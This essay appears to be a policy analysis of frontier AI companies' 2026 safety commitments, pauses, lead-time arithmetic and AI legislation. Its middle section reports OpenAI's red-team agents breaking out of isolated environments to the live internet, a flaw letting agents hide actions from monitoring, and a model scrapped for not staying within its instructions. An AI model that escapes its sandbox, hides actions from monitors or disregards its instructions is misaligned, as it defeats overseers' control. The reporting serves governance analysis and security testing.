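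Under its old policy, Anthropic planned for strong precautions and could lower them if rivals did not take similar ones. Under the new policy, it commits to weaker precautions and will go further only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic had planned to protect more capable models against theft by governments, but that protection is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any precaution already in place.

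Anthropic made the change partly because it feared falling behind less careful companies. It also thought the old rules discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had reached a danger threshold would trigger very expensive precautions or a pause.

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, first reacted badly to the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted attention that a gloomy report will not. They also thought a real pause would have been a convincing sign of serious danger and might have pushed governments to act. They feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They said that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

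On reflection they took a more favourable view. They saw three options for a company that would fall behind if it paused alone. It could pause anyway. It could keep the promise and use the exception for careless rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its own added risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

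Their argument is persuasive about honesty but less so about the result. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to lower its precautions openly and make a case to the American government for regulation. Under the new one, it can go ahead without an exception. Anthropic does now publish a report on its overall risk every three to six months. If it relies on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. But Anthropic largely judges its own progress, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

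### What the leading companies did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each held something back during the year, though neither had a clear lead for most of it.

| Company | What it held back | Time | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | The model was too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | An agent had gained limited internet access |
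| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Scrapped; GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November | It did not stay reliably within its instructions |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Security and alignment |

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September led it to repair several security flaws. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its own isolated research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its services, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had found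 a flaw earlier in the year that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

OpenAI probably lost little of its position by scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the replacement beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of long professional tasks at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI chose the test, but independent scores also show the two companies close together.

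OpenAI did not slow down everywhere. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rated Critical for hacking, to ordinary paying customers. OpenAI's rules require it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra kept the protections OpenAI had built for the first Astra. In OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, Terra matched the first Astra at a tenth of the price per token (the small chunks of text by which companies charge). A leader can therefore spread an ability widely within two months of reaching it, before any follower has caught up. The release was consistent with OpenAI's rule, because the rule depends on safeguards and not on how long the world has had to prepare.

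Anthropic's November delay affects the first and most expensive stage of training. UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving abilities to security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 internal weaknesses and now trained sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to recover part of the lost time.

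Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI. So Google kept releasing models while the other two leading companies held some back. The releases don't show that Google cut its testing, and a company that had no comparable accident may have had less reason to stop.

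### Whether anyone can check a delay

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic could know whether its delay was real. The company never published the original November date, no outsider will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised the same doubt, asking whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such an obvious deception.

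Anthropic's share-sale documents provide some better evidence. In October, the company had already disclosed in them a delay of "more than a month" and listed safety measures among the risks to investors. False statements in those documents can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something. The article's stronger complaint is that the company gave up little that customers would notice. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and new Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

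Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors were not worried about the cost of the delay, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

The company has also promised that when a newly trained model advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. The exemption is hard to police, since a better way to train a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

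To address the problem of trust, Amodei proposes having outside evaluators work inside the companies, as regulators' supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, so it could easily ask them to confirm when training was due to start, when it did start, and whether anyone used a new model during the 14 days. Tech Trenches notes that the company has not said that anyone checks the 14 days. Until somebody does, the delay is better evidence that Anthropic intends to show restraint than that it has done so.

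OpenAI published its own call for limits on the same day as Amodei's essay. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other companies to promise the same. The statement had no numerical limit, date or enforcement body, so there is even less to check.

### How much time a lead can buy

If a rival will reach the same ability without help, a leader that stops can hold the ability back only until that rival gets there:

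**time gained = the shorter of the leader's delay and its lead**

Suppose a leader could build a dangerous model now but waits six months, and an independent rival is two months behind. The rival builds a model with the same dangerous ability after two months and takes the lead. The leader's last four months of waiting make its own model safer but don't delay the dangerous ability any further.

The result is different if the follower depends on the leader. Suppose the follower would need two years alone, but only four months with the leader's example. Without a pause, the leader has the ability now and the follower has it in month 4. With a six-month pause, the leader has it in month 6 and the follower in month 10. Both get it six months later, and the leader is still first. A pause therefore works best when followers depend on the leader's example, which is also when that example adds most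 to the risk.

The leading American companies are closer to the independent kind. Models usually stay on top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay by one company could use up most of its lead. If all the American companies paused together, the limit would be their lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. He hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research. One company can't provide that by holding back alone, and even a joint American pause probably couldn't without Chinese cooperation or a longer lead.

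A rival may also stop at about the same time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI that autumn about as much as Anthropic's delay had slowed Anthropic. If so, neither gained much on the other, though both may have lost ground to Google. A company that gave up its lead would lose money, but the world would be worse off only if the new leader were less careful or moved faster.

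Some kinds of waiting delay a developer much less than stopping would. During Anthropic's 14 days, researchers can still use the previous model. If the new one would have made their work 20% faster, they lose 2.8 days of work at the old speed, which takes about 2.3 days to make up at the new speed. On the same assumption, the 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would set them back 15 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the delays would be 7 and 45 days. Such a wait slows the leader most when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when Amodei thinks people most need the time. It does not stop the company from using the model for other work.

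### What followers owe

A leader's pause gives the world less time if followers use it to race ahead. Whether followers owe the leader any restraint is less clear. H.L.A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people limit their own freedom under shared rules, those who have benefited owe the same restraint in return. Robert Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who take turns spending a day entertaining everyone over a public address system. He thought a man who has enjoyed listening does not owe them a day of his own if he never agreed to the scheme.

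Like Nozick's neighbours, a leader that pauses alone can't create a duty for Z.ai or Mistral by stopping. A follower that continues at its planned speed does nothing worse than before, but one that cuts its tests short to take the lead is taking a new risk. Companies that have publicly supported a slower pace owe more. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal in September, so it would be hard for OpenAI or xAI to say they never agreed to anything. But a favourable response to a general plan falls short of a promise to stop when a rival does.

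The duty to adopt known safeguards doesn't depend on any agreement. In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but in the T.J. Hooper case (1932) an American appeals court held the owners liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. Under this reasoning, a follower could not defend itself by showing that most competitors also lacked a safeguard that one company had already shown to work.

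Hand later suggested judging whether someone has been careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a safeguard costs a leader $100 million to invent and a follower $10 million to copy, and for each company it removes a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, which is $50 million of expected damage. Hand's rule would require the follower to adopt the safeguard but not the leader to invent it. But if two followers copy it, the three companies together spend $120 million and prevent $150 million of expected damage. So it makes sense for leaders to develop and publish safeguards even when the damage prevented at their own company would not justify the cost, and for followers to help pay.

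Followers sometimes invent a better method, and Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's precaution if it costs the same or less would then apply to the leader. Williams and Freund want other companies to make the same promise. But the promise doesn't cover more expensive precautions, which may matter most as models become more dangerous.

A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't copy safeguards that depend on controlling access. But being behind the leader can let it do more than the leader could, such as publishing tests of hacking ability or warning software owners about flaws before release. It can also delay release if the owners need another two months. Waiting hurts a follower's reputation for novelty less than it would hurt the leader's, but the follower may still lose users to the next open-weight developer.

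### What the law looks at

Existing laws assign duties mostly by a developer's size and training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), and not by which developer is ahead.

| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose general-purpose models pose large-scale risks, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
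| California SB 53 | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and test summaries, report serious incidents | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, after amendments | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

Illinois also has a law on transparency about AI risks, SB 315. Voluntary policies helped shape such laws. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and describe these frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and European laws. A leader's voluntary commitments can therefore become legal duties for its followers a few years later.

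The EU AI Act comes closest to taking a developer's position into account. It places extra duties on developers of models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and it presumes a model does so if its training used more than a set amount of computing. But that threshold doesn't rise automatically as the frontier advances, so a company can fall well behind and still have the same duties.

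The opposite problem arises when a follower is efficient. Suppose a leader uses 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations to reach some ability, and the amount needed falls fourfold each year. A follower that arrives four months later needs about 0.94 × 10²⁶. That is below California's threshold, so the state's law would not cover its model, even though the model would be just as dangerous. A follower that exceeds the threshold but has little revenue would also have lighter duties than a rich company with a weaker model.

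Amodei wants a federal law that would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, and a government agency or a tester it licensed would examine the model. The government could block models that crossed certain thresholds without matching safeguards. All of these companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A law that covered only the leader would have to change its target several times a year. Including companies near the frontier avoids this, and it prevents those just behind from gaining by taking no precautions while the leader waits.

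Critics think such rules would protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that leading companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also thought Amodei had said too little about who would control the regulator. Tech Trenches also argues that the rules would favor leading companies, because of their cost. If testing, evaluators and paperwork cost every covered company $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of the income of a company earning $50 billion and 10% for one earning $500 million. The law would spare small companies that stay well behind the frontier but make the frontier harder for them to reach.

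That is a good reason to scale fees with revenue or have the government pay for tests. It is a weaker reason to exempt a small company from the tests, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its owner's revenue. The waiting period also affects companies differently from a fee. Every company waits equally long, but a leader that relies heavily on its own models for research loses more from waiting than one that doesn't.

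Anthropic's private lobbying gives the critics a better case. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, which became public in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents, which might have weakened parts of the Californian law that Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy manager said soon afterwards that the company would revise the part about state laws. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed. Tech Trenches adds that he named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit, so companies at the frontier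 ended 2026 with no legal duty to wait.
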